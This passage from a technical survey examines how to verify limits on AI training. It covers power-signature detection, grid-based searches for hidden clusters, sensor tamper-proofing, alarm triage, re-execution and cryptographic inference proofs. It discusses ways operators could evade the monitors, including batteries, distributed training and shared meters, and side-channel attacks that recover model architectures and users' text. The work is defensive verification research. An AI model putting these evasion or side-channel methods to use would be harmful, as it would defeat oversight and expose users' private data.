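and multiplied the factors together as the day went on. A suspicious window with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while an ordinary one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. At an honest site the factors average 1, and the chance that the total ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000 if the windows are independent. The test raises an alarm at that level. Three of 2,000 simulated honest days did so, which is consistent with the limit.

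With the cheaper form, 13 per cent of runs escaped detection for the whole day. For 25 of the 200 runs, the total did not tend to grow, so watching for longer would not have helped. A better tracker might catch some of them. Adding up the evidence from all paths, instead of using only the best one, raised detection of the cheaper form from 28 to 36 per cent of windows.

For an operator with a fixed number of chips, a 93 per cent penalty turns a three-month training run into one of almost six months. Tuning the training settings reduced the penalty to 81 per cent. It may differ for a frontier model, which would be thousands of times larger than the model in the experiment. The researchers' formula for estimating such penalties predicted 163 per cent for the form with the larger penalty, but they measured 267 per cent.

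### Other loads with a rhythm

The tracker detects a repeating schedule, which work other than training can also have. The researchers simulated five kinds of work that train no model, including a non-AI program running in a loop and inference requests arriving in regular waves. Three more elaborate detectors each labelled at least 97 per cent of the recordings of every kind as training.

Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training. Kimpson and colleagues expect exceptions, such as servers that process large batches of text overnight or only do prefill. They also found, on a real A100, that the chip's own power management caused an oscillation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. This should matter less at a large site, where thousands of chips would oscillate independently.

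Power equipment is another source. At a data centre not used for AI training, Mishra and colleagues recorded the grid voltage and found lines at 1 Hz intervals, caused by regular dips in voltage. A verifier could list each site's known background frequencies and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. But making the list requires access to the site's hardware, and an operator that knew the listed frequencies could move its training to one of them.

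### What real clusters show

Researchers have published few power measurements from large training sites, and these cover a wider range of rhythms than the simulation. The main rhythm at the 100-megawatt site that Mishra and colleagues studied included a component at 0.4 Hz. This frequency is within the tracker's search range, but the simulation's main training run had a faster rhythm, except in some tests where the operator deliberately shifted it. Choukse and colleagues report that the interval between drops in GPU power can range from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job.

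In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) used published power logs from smaller jobs. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight Llama model on 16 H100s took about 10 seconds per step, a frequency of about 0.1 Hz, which is below the tracker's range. The GPUs' power swung by 21 to 22 per cent. A verifier could search lower frequencies, but would need frames longer than the tracker's 16 seconds to capture several steps.

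Mishra and colleagues also wrote a program that divides a power recording wherever its spectrum changes. In three hours of data from the 100-megawatt site, recorded in July 2025, it found the start and end of all five main bursts of activity, with no false divisions in the quiet periods. A verifier could use such a program to notice when a site that had declared steady inference switched to something else. The program would not identify the new work, and an ordinary software change might also trigger it.

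### Power smoothing and batteries

An honest operator may still smooth out the rhythm in its power draw to protect the grid. Choukse and colleagues tested software called Firefly that gives GPUs extra matrix multiplications whenever their activity drops, and it slowed training by less than 5 per cent. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program that detects an idle GPU within about 5 milliseconds. This filler work also complicates energy accounting, because it uses power for computation that no declared job needs.

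In the simulation, the tracker detected every run even when the operator filled the quiet phases with extra work. That result may not apply to a site with only one job. The simulated site always also ran eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, and their rhythms may have stood out more once the main job's power draw was nearly flat.

Newer hardware has built-in power smoothing. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with capacitors that store 65 joules per GPU. The capacitors charge when the GPUs draw little power and discharge when they draw a lot. In a test with a large language model, the new supplies cut peak grid demand by 30 per cent and removed most of the rapid swings.

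Whether any rhythm remains depends on the size and length of the power swings. Suppose a GPU draws 1,000 watts less for the last 0.3 seconds of each one-second step. Levelling this out completely would require absorbing and releasing 210 joules per step. These capacitors hold less than a third of that, so they would weaken the rhythm but not erase it. Batteries, like those in the rack system that Jensen and colleagues designed, could hold far more.

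Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate energy storage large enough to flatten the load. They acknowledge that such storage would not slow training, though the operator would have to buy and maintain it and would lose some energy in every charge cycle. It may threaten the method more than any of the eight strategies they tested, because an operator could install it openly to help the grid.

The verifier could measure power between the energy storage and the chips, or measure the power going in and out of the storage itself, which has to follow the training rhythm to cancel it. Measuring at the storage is fairly easy if one large battery serves the building. But *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the field, calls storage in the rack the most developed device-level option, and NVIDIA's capacitors are also in the rack. With storage in the racks, the verifier would need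 meters inside every rack and would lose much of the convenience of a single meter for the building.

### Training in separate groups

The swings add up only if all the chips take each step together. Methods such as DiLoCo, published in 2023, relax this requirement. They divide the chips into groups, each of which trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging changes with the others. Each group has its own rhythm, so a site with many groups would produce many faint lines instead of one strong one.

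A few groups would probably not be enough to hide a run. In one of the simulated evasion tests, the main run used as little as 20 per cent of the site's power, and the eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs used the rest. The tracker still raised an alarm every time. Hundreds of groups might be enough, and Kimpson and colleagues limit their claims to synchronised training. Groups that pause to exchange their changes might also create a slower rhythm, but Parshall found no published power measurements of a DiLoCo-style run.

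The groups also don't have to be in the same building or at sites the operator has declared, and a meter at a declared data centre can't help find undeclared ones.

### Finding undeclared sites from the grid

Parshall asks whether electricity grid records could reveal such sites in the United States. The study uses the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, which would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than roughly 16 H100s. With the rest of the servers and cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. That rules out an ordinary household connection, so Parshall concentrates on businesses.

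A hidden site with its own meter would stand out because it runs day and night. Most businesses close at night, so their average demand is about half of their peak. About 943,000 US commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, six had an average above 90 per cent of their peak in a typical month. If the same share applied to the 943,000, inspectors would have about 7,000 buildings to check.

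Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

A site that shares the meter of a larger business is much harder to find. Parshall assumes that it goes unnoticed if the business uses at least five times as much power, which leaves about 235,000 places to hide 16 chips. Inspectors would then have to visit businesses at random. If N businesses could hide a site, S of them do, and inspectors visit k, the chance that they miss every site is about (1 − k/N)^S. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, they need

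k = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/S)).

A run of 10²⁶ operations needs 131 such sites to finish in two years. The formula gives about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year. For comparison, the US workplace-safety agency OSHA carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

| Size of the hidden run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections per year | Inspections per year in Parshall's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
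| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and inspectors only have to find one. The method is weakest at 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Memory limits help inspectors because each site has to hold a full copy of the model. If the operator kept to the draft treaty's memory limit, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need 298 sites instead of 131.

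These figures assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips, and that grid records reveal every hidden site in a business too small to meet the five-times rule. When Parshall tested a simple check for lasting rises in monthly energy use, it missed 17 to 26 per cent of such sites. With that check and inspections that succeed only half the time, the totals rise almost fourfold, to about 10,000 inspections a year for 10²⁶ operations and more than 90,000 for 10²⁵.

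The training rhythm might narrow the search. Parshall added the logged power of real training jobs to recordings from two research campuses in California. Power lines normally have three live wires. When all 16 chips drew from one wire, the detector found the rhythm in nearly every hour, even on a line supplying more than 5 megawatts. The rhythm was mostly lost among the other loads when the chips' load was spread evenly over the three wires. The logs were software readings averaged over a second, not measurements at the wall. Parshall also says that AI wrote the appendices containing these tests.

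False alarms are a larger obstacle. The detector was designed to raise about one a day on each line, but in some weeks it raised many more because the ordinary loads had changed. Even one a day would add up to about six million a month across the roughly 200,000 local distribution lines in the United States.

The search also misses sites that generate their own power. More efficient chips would make hidden sites smaller, and some newer hardware needs only about 15 kilowatts to match 16 H100s. Parshall's conclusions apply only where inspectors can trust the country's grid and meter readings. A government enforcing rules on its own companies could meet that condition, but one hiding its own training could alter the records before a foreign inspector saw them.

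## Protecting the sensor and the operator's secrets

A government that can alter its grid records can also try to interfere with a sensor in its own data centre, so the verifier has to protect every device it relies on. The operator, meanwhile, worries that a sensor good enough to expose hidden training may also reveal how its models work or what its customers write. These concerns conflict because more detailed readings are harder to fake but also reveal more about the operator's models and customers.

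### Securing the reading

Neither H200 study tested its method against an operator who tampers with the probe. Kimpson assumes the operator cannot touch it, and Gargiulo and Kulp note that a probe in real use would need some mechanism to guarantee its readings. That mechanism would have to protect everything between the power cable and the stored recording. Otherwise, an operator might move the coil to another cable, feed a fake signal into the digitiser, or replace recordings on their way to the verifier. The digitiser's clock needs protection too. If it ran 10 per cent slow, a timed challenge that took 14 seconds would seem to take 12.6, and a training rhythm of 1 Hz would appear at about 1.1 Hz.

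As with on-chip counters, signing the readings would reveal whether they were changed later, and putting a time and serial number on each one would reveal whether any were missing. But a signature proves only which device produced a reading. A device attached to the wrong cable would still produce valid signatures, so somebody also has to watch the hardware.

Baker and colleagues would use cameras and put measuring devices in tamper-evident packaging, which shows whether anyone has opened it. Packaging that keeps an attacker out is much harder to make. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) suggests setting the electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles. Inspectors who know the exact pattern can check later whether it has changed, but this cannot reveal tampering during manufacture. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability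 as a Data Center Security Property* (2025) proposes linking signed evidence from each component with cameras and access logs, and letting outside auditors check it.

Inspectors don't have to examine every device. If an operator has altered a share p of them and inspectors examine n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

provided that inspectors recognise every altered device they examine. For a 95 per cent chance, they need to examine 59 devices if 5 per cent are altered and 299 if 1 per cent are. That is practical for checking seals, but not for taking servers apart. At MIRI's price of about $4 million per rack, destroying ten racks costs $40 million, and this gives a 95 per cent chance of success only if at least 26 per cent of the racks are altered.

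A sensor that nobody has tampered with can still miss some of the power. The probe in both H200 studies misses the current that the card draws through its slot in the server, for which the standard allows up to 75 watts. This may matter little for recognising training, because the phases of a training step still show up in the current through the main cable, but it matters more for measuring how much work the chip did. In the most favourable case calculated for the A100, at most 5.9% of the chip's capacity could be used for hidden computation. If up to 75 watts went unmeasured, the same formula would give a limit of about 15%.

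Larger gaps are possible at the level of a rack or building. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors may have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Inspectors could also compare the meter reading with the heat the site gives off and the size of its cooling and electrical equipment. These checks are rough, but almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, whichever cable supplied it.

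The operator needs protection from the sensor as well, since a rival could hide equipment for spying or sabotage inside it. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design, and that the operator scan the sensors and take apart a random sample. Keeping the sensors off the internet would stop them from sending secrets out and would make it harder to send a sabotage command to many of them at once. Inspectors could read the logs on site while the operator's staff watch, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

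### Retrofitted sensors and built-in protections

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would move the verifier's check into the chip or right next to it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design with an auditable "guarantee processor" inside a secure enclosure. The processor checks whether the chip follows an agreed rule, such as a limit on the operations in a training run, and issues a signed certificate if it does. The operator can show the certificate to others without revealing its code or data. The parties can update the rule only if enough of the stakeholders they named in advance approve.

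In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor. It can then monitor how chips exchange data, which a current probe cannot do. This is useful because each chip in a large training run, viewed alone, may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The guarantee processor could also block work that breaks the rules, whereas a probe can only report it.

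Cost and timing favour equipment that inspectors can add to existing chips. According to Baker and colleagues, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in protection would take years to displace the older ones. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) warns data-centre operators that they must state their security needs while a chip is still being designed, because they cannot influence the design afterwards. It also notes that the threat models for current commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks, which a verifier has to expect from a chip's owner.

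Retrofitting every data-centre chip with a separate sensor would mean making and installing millions of devices. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept hardware costs rising by 1 to 2 per cent in typical circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and perhaps 20 per cent with high-level support. These figures are design targets rather than estimates of what a flexHEG would cost.

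The two approaches also require trust in different parties. A sensor on the power cable works even if neither side trusts the chip's manufacturer, but protection inside the chip then works only if both sides can inspect the design and compare it with scans of finished chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result. A single dishonest manufacturer then could not falsify a certificate, though each extra processor might give someone another way to sabotage the chip.

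A determined state could probably get past the physical protection. Petrie and Aarne think this is probably true of even the best secure enclosures available today, though the cost per device is unknown. Some Cold War seals were apparently breakable too. But opening thousands of enclosures under cameras without being noticed is much harder than opening one in a laboratory.

Little of this equipment has faced a serious attack. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one team builds monitoring hardware and another tries to defeat it. The first design is a replaceable server module that starts before the main computer, checks the firmware and signs power readings. The company aims to estimate an H100's computation from its power with an error of at most 10 per cent.

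### What physical signals can reveal

Researchers have extracted secrets from the emissions of AI hardware for years. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor near a GPU's power cable, where a verifier would also put its probe. They used the signal to reconstruct the type, size and order of the layers in image-recognition networks. They found that the signal depended on the kind of operation and hardly at all on the numbers in it. This is only partly reassuring, because later measurements on the A100 found that the values in a matrix can change the chip's power draw considerably.

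The sensor no longer has to be close to the chip to reveal a network's architecture. In *Peering inside the black-box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues recovered architectures from up to 6 metres away on five consumer GPUs, identifying the boundaries between layers with 97.6 per cent accuracy and the layers' settings with 94.0 per cent. *Kraken* (2026) extracted weights from a GPU's matrix-multiplying circuits at close range, in tests on convolutional layers, which are common in image networks. The evidence that a language model's weights leak at a distance is still exploratory.

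Users' text may be at risk too, particularly with a *mixture of experts*, a language model that contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The choice of experts depends on the text, so a record of the choices contains information about what the user wrote. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) inferred private inputs in healthcare records with 99.8 per cent success and reconstructed model responses with 92.8 per cent success. The attacks observed the experts through performance counters and shared memory on the machine, not through power or magnetism. A verifier that asked for detailed counters to check a model's size could therefore receive private information with them.

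Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied an open model that uses four of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. From only the list of experts chosen for each token, they recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens in 32-token passages. Adding errors to the list reduced accuracy but did not remove the leak. They suggest that power or magnetic readings could reveal which experts a model is using, but they started from the correct list and did not test this.

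Their concern applies to a data centre with a probe on every GPU, because if each GPU holds different experts, the verifier could see which experts were busy. Commercial servers make this harder by processing many users' tokens together. Even with a single prompt, Ding and colleagues could observe only how many tokens went to each expert during prefill, not which tokens.

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recovered text directly from magnetic signals. The model had about one billion weights and ran on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer, answering one request at a time. They identified with 97.2 per cent accuracy which of 50 medical and privacy-related words the model had generated. The model had about 128,000 possible tokens, and for words absent from their training data, the right token was among their first 100 guesses 67 per cent of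 the time. They also recovered the general meaning of prompts.

None of these studies recovered users' text from the power cable of a data-centre GPU. An operator would still have reason to worry, because a verifier could store years of recordings and apply better methods to them later.

### How little data is enough

The verifier could collect less data. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the number of readings 256-fold, to about 38,000 per second, accuracy on undisguised work fell by only about two percentage points. This may be because the current varies mostly at low frequencies. In Kimpson's recordings, 99.3 per cent of the variation in the current during training was below 20 kHz.

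The slower rate of 38,000 readings per second may be less suitable for detecting disguised training. The extra test for mixtures of LoRA and inference identifies brief idling by its high-frequency noise, which includes a 500 kHz tone that a sensor at this rate cannot register. Nobody has published a test of the disguises at the slower rate.

A slow sensor also needs an electrical filter to remove fast changes before the digitiser records them, because otherwise those changes appear as false slow signals. Kimpson's digitiser had no such filter, and while the chip was idle the false signals may have had up to 13 times the variance of the real ones. The filter would also help the operator, who can test it. If software deleted the fast detail instead, the operator might have to take the verifier's word for it.

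Even 38,000 readings per second is a lot of information. The table compares what a verifier could receive from one chip, assuming 16 bits per reading and 32 bits per feature.

| Data from one chip | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Current at 9.8 million readings per second | 156 million |
| Current at 38,000 readings per second | 610,000 |
| 25 features for each five-second window | 160 |
| One alarm or all-clear for each five-second window | 0.2 |

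One token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes about 18 bits to encode. If someone had secretly rigged the device to smuggle out text, the features could carry up to nine tokens per second, while the alarms would take 90 seconds to carry one. Compression would raise both rates somewhat. Reducing the data to features therefore does not by itself protect users' text, but reducing it to alarms comes close.

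Metering the building's electricity supply also limits the data collected. Two to four readings per second for the whole site are enough to detect the rhythm of a large training run, and each reading combines the power use of thousands of chips. The readings reveal very little about any one user, but they show how busy the site is, which a company may also want to keep secret.

If the verifier receives only alarms, it can't examine the recordings behind them, so it can't tell whether the absence of an alarm means that nothing is wrong or that the monitor's reference recordings are corrupted. One solution is to keep the recordings and the detector in a box that both the verifier and the operator trust. The verifier could then run a known training workload on the chip to confirm that the box raises an alarm, without taking the raw readings away.

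For larger analyses, the verifier could use the secured cluster that Baker and colleagues propose for running declared workloads. The verifier supplies and protects the computers, and the operator controls the surrounding room, including its cables, radio signals and anything people carry out. If the operator knows which tests the verifier will run, it can predict some results and check that little else leaves the room. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets a stricter rule that confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even encrypted. Its design uses off-the-shelf parts and depends on guards and inspections to make sure people install them correctly.

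### Limiting leakage to kilobits per second

Information can also leave a rack without passing through the verifier's equipment. A verifier might look for undeclared work using network taps, which copy the data passing between racks or out of the building. MIRI's proposal addresses the risk that an operator deliberately evades these taps by sending data another way, such as by radio, by sound or through the power cables. Blocking every such channel completely would be very expensive, so the proposal allows a leak of a few kilobits per second.

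The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most information that a channel can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N).

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. With 10,000 Hz available and a signal as strong as the noise, the limit is 10,000 × log₂(2) = 10,000 bits per second. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the limit is about 66,600 bits per second. To limit a 1 GHz channel to 1,000 bits per second, the verifier has to keep the noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

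The verifier can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and add noise of its own. Because the verifier generates the noise, it can subtract it from its sensor readings and check for hidden transmissions. Inspectors would look for transmitters and other equipment that has no legitimate use in a server.

Power cables are the hardest part to secure, because a filter has to let the electricity through. Commercial filters also let through signals in the kilohertz range. An eight-rack unit has 64 power cables, which could each carry 66,600 bits per second, or 4.3 million in total. MIRI expects added noise to reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable. A building's meter could still detect the slow rhythm of training through such filters. A fast probe on a single chip would have to be inside the shielding and send its results out over a monitored link.

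At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes about three and a half years. But the limit applies to each rack or group of racks, and an operator could divide the model among them. A hundred groups, each leaking a different part at that rate, would need 13 days. Text is far more compact than weights, and 5,000 bits per second is enough to send about 280 tokens per second. A limit designed to stop hidden training or the removal of a whole model would therefore do little to protect users' conversations from someone listening outside.

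The parts for eight racks would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the racks' price. Guards and inspections would be extra. The estimate comes from a three-week survey of the literature, and the price of mass-produced power filters is especially uncertain. MIRI recommends building a prototype and attacking it before anyone relies on the design.

The proposal also suggests keeping the sensors' full sensitivity secret, so that an operator can never be sure a hidden signal is weak enough to escape notice. This secrecy would be hard to combine with the open, jointly inspected devices that Baker and colleagues want. It would also prevent the operator from knowing how much the sensors reveal.

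## From an alarm to a finding of violation

Even if nobody has tampered with the sensor, the verifier still has to find out what caused an alarm. An alarm from a labelled classifier points to training, but a signature check raises one for any undeclared workload, which could be hidden training, a physics simulation or an unrecorded new version of the chatbot.

Nuclear inspectors are in a similar position when they find a broken seal, or less uranium in a store than the records show. They call this an anomaly, and it gives them grounds to ask for an explanation and look further, but it does not prove that a country has diverted material to a weapon.

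In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of MIRI writes that a technical mismatch could come from cheating, from a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or from a mistake in the verifier's software. An operator that can blame every anomaly on a malfunction has less to fear from being caught, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to learn in advance what usually causes false alarms, and to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice. He leaves the details of that procedure open in this draft and asks experts in nuclear and chemical verification for advice.

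An operator with something to hide could refuse the next disclosure. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach.

The inquiry does not have to succeed every time to deter cheating. Cankaya borrows a model from cryptography in which a cheater wants above all to stay hidden. Such a cheater is deterred if

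probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

If the penalty for being caught is ten times what a state hopes to gain, any chance of detection above 10 per cent is enough to deter it. The model is less reassuring if the state expects hidden training to give it a decisive lead, because there may then be no penalty that outweighs the gain.

### Alarms across 100,000 chips

In Kimpson's test, the signature check raised one false alarm in 8.8 GPU-hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour, or 270,000 a day. This estimate is rough, because the chip was idle for most of the test and one alarm is too few to establish a rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a single event runs from about 300 to 63,000 alarms an hour across the site.

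Whether the alarms are independent doesn't affect the average number of false alarms, but it does affect how much work it takes to explain them. Inspectors can explain 10,000 alarms at once if a single software update caused them all, but not if each has a separate cause. The estimates below assume independent alarms at the measured rate, which gives an average of 2.7 false alarms per GPU per day.

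The verifier could watch each GPU for longer before acting. If it investigated only GPUs that raised at least ten alarms in a day, it would flag about 54 of the 100,000 by chance. But a GPU that hid two short training sessions a day would reach ten alarms on fewer than one day in a hundred. A GPU that trained all day might raise only one long alarm, so the verifier would also need to investigate any alarm that lasted longer than a set limit.

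Pooling alarms from the whole site makes a larger violation easier to see. The hourly total at an honest site would typically vary by only about 107 around its average of 11,000. If 1,000 GPUs each raised one extra alarm an hour, the total would rise by 1,000, about nine times the typical variation. Ten such GPUs would make no visible difference. The verifier would also have to know the alarm rate at an honest site very accurately, because a 10 per cent increase after a software update would look much like a violation involving 1,000 GPUs. Even a reliable total would not show which chips to inspect.

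Inspectors can limit their work by auditing a random sample of alarms instead of reducing the number of alarms. Suppose they can investigate 300 alarms a day and always recognise a real one. If 1,000 GPUs are hiding work and each raises one real alarm a day, inspectors have a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one real alarm on the first day and a 96 per cent chance within three days. If only ten GPUs are hiding work, inspectors need about nine months to reach a 95 per cent chance.

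All three methods are much better at catching large violations than small ones. Missing small violations may be acceptable under a compute threshold. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 1,000 GPUs could complete 10²⁵ operations in about ten months, while ten would need 79 years. But an operator could hide ten GPUs' worth of work at each of many sites, and a verifier that judged each site separately would miss the total.

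### Six layers of evidence

To investigate the remaining alarms, the verifier needs other kinds of evidence. Drawing on 18 interviews with experts, Baker and colleagues reviewed the options in 2025 and grouped them into six layers. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own if states developed it fully, and that several layers together would cover each other's weaknesses.

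| Layer | What it could add after a power alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A trustworthy log of what the chip ran | Both sides must trust the chip's design and its supplier |
| Network taps | The data that chips sent to one another | Work that sends nothing past a tap leaves no record |
| Analog sensors, combined with re-execution | Whether the declared jobs are genuine and account for the power used | Unexplained power does not identify the job that used it |
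| Whistleblower programmes | Who ordered the work and why | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Staff may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Evidence about secret sites and intentions | Other countries may be unable to check it |

Suppose a site declares one chatbot but uses more power than the chatbot needs. The power reading can't identify the model responsible, because two models of the same size may draw almost the same power. Re-executing a sample of the chatbot's recorded work may confirm that the records are genuine, but it can't reveal an extra job that was left out of them. A network tap might reveal that job if it sent data between racks. Otherwise, an engineer who worked on it might still tell the inspectors.

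The three layers that depend on people need the least new technology. A large hidden training run would require many engineers, any of whom could become a whistleblower. However, a state can threaten staff and choose loyal ones. Better lie detectors might help inspectors, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

### Re-execution from committed records

The verifier can use re-execution to test the operator's explanation of an alarm. But an operator who knew which job the verifier would check could prepare a false record for it. Cankaya's design prevents this by making the operator commit to its records in advance.

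The network taps calculate a *hash* of the traffic, a short number that changes if anybody alters the data. The taps sign the hashes and send them to the verifier. The operator keeps the data, which contain its business secrets and its customers' messages. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random, and the operator must load the matching data onto a set of isolated computers. The computers rerun the work, compare the results with the record, and release only an answer in a form both sides agreed on beforehand.

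Checking a random sample of records takes less work than checking them all. If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,000 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day, so 3,000 would be a small fraction of the total.

After an alarm, the verifier can request everything the suspect chip did in the minutes that triggered the alarm, rather than relying on chance. It can identify this work from the records of which hardware ran each job and when. If rerunning the work reproduces the output and uses about as much power as the sensor recorded, the reference recordings were probably incomplete. If the output matches but the rerun uses much less power, the chip was probably running something else as well. The comparison has to allow for differences between chips and clock speeds, which also limit how far re-execution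 can reduce the hidden-compute bound.

A matching output shows that a particular program ran, but not that the program was permitted, so somebody also has to inspect the code. An operator could disguise the code, and Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an unsolved problem. No general method can determine what every possible program does. An agreement could avoid much of this difficulty by allowing only models and serving software on an approved list. Inspectors would then study each program once and afterwards check only that it was the one that ran.

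Taps can also catch violations that leave no trace in power draw. For Cankaya, the hardest violation is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud or a covert influence campaign. The chips would do the same kind of inference as for any other customer. This is one reason Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, and thinks it is not enough to verify the total number of training operations or the shares of computation used for training and inference.

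The draft also requires the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, preferably less than 1 per cent, and to be ready to install within weeks or months. But Baker and colleagues list suitable taps and a way to analyse the data they collect among the open research problems.

### Cryptographic proofs

Re-execution requires a trusted place to put the operator's model and data. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which is a mathematical certificate that a computation produced a given result, would remove that requirement because it reveals nothing about the private inputs. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a company could commit to a model once and then prove that each response came from it.

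Anthropic released a prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026 and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick. This is an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which take part in processing each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the costs:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once per model, for about 16 million requests |
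| Producing proofs on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof on an ordinary processor | About 17 seconds |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

At that speed, a proof for 1,000 tokens takes about nine seconds. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours.

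Proving every response would still require 72 GPUs for each GPU serving customers, but proving a random sample of one response in 1,000 would add only about 7 per cent to the GPU time. If an operator secretly used another model for 1 per cent of its responses, about 300 proofs would give the verifier a 95 per cent chance of catching it, and one H100 could produce them in about 47 minutes. As with re-execution, the operator would have to commit to its responses before learning which ones it had to prove.

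FlashProve also has an accuracy problem. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve proves a version of the model in whole-number arithmetic, while companies serve models in floating-point formats. The two versions can give different answers on long texts, or when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. An honest operator would then be unable to prove a genuine response, which would be another kind of false alarm.

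Song's own prototype instead checks random samples of the floating-point computation that actually ran. At the default settings, it accepts a response even if just under half of the computation or of the tokens broke the rules. Lowering this tolerance to 10 per cent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and a proof then takes 6.6 times as much computation. The default may be adequate for catching a company that swaps in a cheaper model to save money, but a state could hide a small amount of other work in each response and stay within the tolerance.

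The software needs checking too. The FlashProve team used Lean, a system for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol's main security properties. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the published paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code match.

For a verifier of chips, the main limitation is that such a proof does not cover the chips themselves. Song explains that it shows that the provider holds a valid record of a computation, but not which GPU performed it. It also does not show what other work the chips did. Constantin mentions that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. They would also need power readings or network taps to check that the same chips were not training new models.

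### Pausing training or limiting it

How an agreement should be monitored depends heavily on whether it stops all training or allows some. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification from training verification. Inference-only verification confirms that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models, which could support a pause on training. Training verification checks that training keeps to agreed restrictions, such as a maximum number of operations.

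AI 2040, a plan from the AI Futures Project, recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later. Companies that build monitoring tools are also working on inference-only verification. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives an example of what such tools should be able to prove, namely that a set of chips is doing only inference.

The technical case for this order is strong. If all training is forbidden, any sign of a backward pass or an optimizer update on a monitored chip is evidence of a breach, and the verifier does not have to determine the training run's size or purpose. Signature checks work best under such a ban. The parties could also restrict the connections between racks, since serving text requires much less communication than ordinary training. At a limit of 10 megabytes per second, one rack would need more than a day to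 send a full set of corrections for a model with a trillion 8-bit weights. Training methods that communicate less often, such as DiLoCo, would make this restriction less effective.

Lui warns against staking most of the technical and political effort on inference-only verification, but does not oppose work on it. Training verification is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue. An agreement that stopped all training would also stop harmless and useful projects, which might make governments and companies less willing to sign.

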